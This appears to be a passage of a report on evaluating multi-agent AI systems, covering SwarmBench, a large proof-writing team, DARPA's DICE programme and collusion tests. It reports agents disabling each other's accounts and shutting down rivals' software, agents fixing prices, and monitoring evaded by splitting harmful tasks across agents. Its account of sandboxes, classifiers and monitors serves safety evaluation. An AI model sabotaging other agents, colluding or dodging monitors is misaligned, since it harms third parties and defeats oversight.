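Replacing a live agent with a short program written by a model makes the group much more like a drone swarm. The rules stay fixed, a tester can read them, and hundreds of programs can play thousands of games with little computation. A developer can reject a dangerous strategy before anyone uses it. The program can't detect that it is in a test, though the model might have detected this when it wrote the program.

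The program still reacts to what other players do, but only in ways its author planned. A live agent can negotiate, change its goals after reading a message, or do something the rules don't cover. Anthropic saw this when it asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' software.

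Some of the agents later worked out what had happened, apologised and agreed to stop. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

In a game with only two moves and no messages, agents could not sabotage each other like this or make peace. Fixed strategies may therefore make a group look safer or more dangerous than it is. A tester could use them to try many group sizes and mixtures with little computation, then repeat the worst cases with live agents in a realistic copy of the system.

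### Teams with a central agent

Many working teams of agents have a leader, unlike Willis and colleagues' players. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) test how well a language model can run such a team. They call these teams "agent swarms", but the teams don't meet this report's definition of a swarm because they have a central agent.

The benchmark has eight tasks with 50 examples each. In each task, a central agent has to create other agents, choose a model for each from a fixed list, and give them instructions. It may not use tools or answer the questions itself. Three tasks mainly test how the central agent divides work: solving hard mathematics problems, downloading the right files, and answering questions about long collections of documents. Three test how it assigns work: reviewing research papers, finding the cause of software failures, and a treasure hunt. The remaining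 two, writing long survey articles and filling in tables from web searches, test how it combines the results.

GPT-5.4 was the best central agent, with an average score of 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. The best single agent scored 24.4. But the single agents ran on the weaker models that did the teams' detailed work, so the gap reflects both teamwork and a stronger model in charge.

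On web searches, the team led by GPT-5.4 scored 38.7, while a different system, in which GPT-5.4 ran its helpers one after another, scored 38.6. Working in parallel therefore seems to have added little accuracy there, though it may have saved time. On the document task, the parallel team did much better, scoring 48.8 against 36.0.

Running more agents at once did not always save more time either. Gao and colleagues measure the time saved by dividing how long the work would take if done one piece at a time by how long it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once but saved less time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably because some agents waited for others or repeated their work.

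A language model also scored how well each central agent divided, assigned and combined the work. Scores were lowest overall for combining results. Gao and colleagues compared the judging model's scores with human ratings, but they accept that this model may still be biased. The best current models outperform all those tested, so the benchmark's method of scoring each stage of teamwork separately is more useful than its ranking.

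Anthropic ran a much larger team in the autumn of 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line, so no judge was necessary. In September, dozens of agents directed by a researcher had taken 11 days to prove the same theorem, used three times as many output tokens and written a proof seven times as long.

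This shows that a thousand agents can finish a difficult job together, but not how much their coordination contributed, because the new team also had a newer model and 47 results that the earlier team had already proved. Anthropic could measure the effect of team size by running the same model with 100 agents and with 1,000, using the same total number of tokens each time.

For safety, Anthropic gave each agent its own sealed-off computer without internet access. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed each of the team's actions. The agents coordinated through a shared database, which gave them an approved place to leave notes that the agents in the July 2026 incident lacked.

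Checking commands one at a time can miss harm that several agents cause together. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic's monitoring failed in the GTG-1002 incident when someone deliberately split harmful tasks among several agents. To measure this risk, a tester could divide forbidden jobs into steps that look harmless, give each step to a different agent, and count how many jobs the monitors stop.

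### DARPA's plan for 100,000 agents

DARPA's DICE programme, whose fault-injection measures appeared earlier, applies defense testing to groups of AI agents with no fixed central controller. Jha's announcement sets out a 36-month plan that begins in the 2027 fiscal year, with the first evaluation in the eighth month. Proposals were due on 25 August 2026, and DARPA expected to make several awards.

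| Phase | Length | Agents | Messages in a mission | Messages needed to recover, for n agents | Opponent in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 500 | 5,000 | grow with n² | A centrally orchestrated team |
| 2 | 15 months | 5,000 | 50,000 | grow with n log n | Other DICE teams |
| 3 | 12 months | 100,000 | 1 million | grow with n | Other DICE teams |

DICE's targets allow an average of ten messages per agent in each phase, while the agents in the July incident averaged nearly 60 messages and files each. DICE also plans to test far larger groups than the one in that incident.

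To measure recovery, the testers will make some agents fail or misbehave and count the messages the group exchanges before it performs acceptably again. Doubling the number of agents, n, doubles this count if it grows with n and quadruples it if it grows with n². The announcement lets the designers of each scenario set the acceptable level of performance, because some groups may never recover fully.

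Counting messages lets DARPA compare teams that use computers of different speeds. But a thousand messages sent at once take far less time than a thousand sent one by one, each after a reply to the last. A team could also lower its count by putting more into each message. Testers should therefore also record elapsed time and message length.

### Measuring whether an agent keeps its role

DICE also aims to measure role coherence, which is how long an agent keeps to its assigned role over repeated steps and messages. A group can't safely plan a hundred steps ahead if its agents tend to abandon their roles after fifty. The target is 1,000 steps in the second phase and 10,000 in the third, while testers feed the agents misleading information.

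Such long runs require very reliable agents. If an agent is equally likely to lose its role at every step, that probability must be below about one in 195,000 per step for the agent to have a 95% chance of lasting 10,000 steps.

Jha proposes this measure of incoherence:

incoherence = variance ÷ (squared bias + variance)

Bias is how far the agent's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other, and the two terms in the brackets add up to the total error. Suppose several supply agents should each order 100 crates a day:

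| Agent | Orders on four days | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 110, 130, 110, 130 | 400 | 100 | 0.2 |
| C | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 99, 101, 99, 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Agent C gets a perfect score even though it orders too much every day. It might have misunderstood its role, or it might be secretly buying crates for an opponent. Agent D gets the worst possible score even though it is never wrong by more than one crate. The ratio shows what kind of error an agent makes, but not how large the error is or how much harm it does, so testers need to report the total error as well.

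The measure can also penalize useful variety. DARPA wants agents that find new plans when conditions change, but an agent that tries different good plans may look incoherent. Jha asks developers to propose ways to distinguish exploration from drift. Another option in the announcement is to compare a model's internal activity with and without a role, then track how closely the agent's activity matches that difference. This requires access to the model's internals, which testers usually don't have for commercial models.

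### Contests, collusion and what DICE leaves out

DICE takes several ideas from the testing of drone swarms. An organisation that tests the systems is not allowed to build them as well. The test team starts with small groups, increases their size in stages and injects faults along the way. It must also create the centrally orchestrated team that the others have to beat in the first phase. Because a weak opponent would make the others' results look better than they are, the test team will release its version two months before the evaluation and can keep improving it until then. The other teams may also try to build stronger versions.

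From the second phase on, the developers' teams compete against each other. A good opponent will look for weaknesses, much as an adaptive search does. The test team will keep the final scenarios secret until the last contest. But a contest only ranks the teams. All of them could share the same dangerous weakness, and a few contests can't show that a failure is rare.

The announcement also calls for scenarios that bring out collaboration, competition and collusion. Jha compares them to traffic simulations, which engineers can use to find conditions that cause a local jam, and wants something similar for reasoning agents.

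Anthropic has already tried one such scenario, in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Full competition in this type of game should push prices close to cost, so the remaining margin is a simple measure of how far competition has failed.

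The margin does not show whether the agents are responding to each other or making the same choice because they are copies. To find out, a tester could hide the public list or replace half the agents with ones running on another model. If the prices still match with the list hidden, the agents' similarity is the more likely explanation. The agents' messages would also help, but they can't settle the question when the agents have no private channel.

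DICE is less likely to reveal how agents go wrong on their own, because the test team will simulate failed, compromised and rogue agents by telling agents to behave that way. Huang and colleagues found that agents don't always follow such instructions. The programme will also run its demonstrations in simulation, without detailed physics, so it won't measure the reality gap for drones or other machines. It excludes scenarios that deal only with cybersecurity, although the July agents did their damage by breaking into computer systems.
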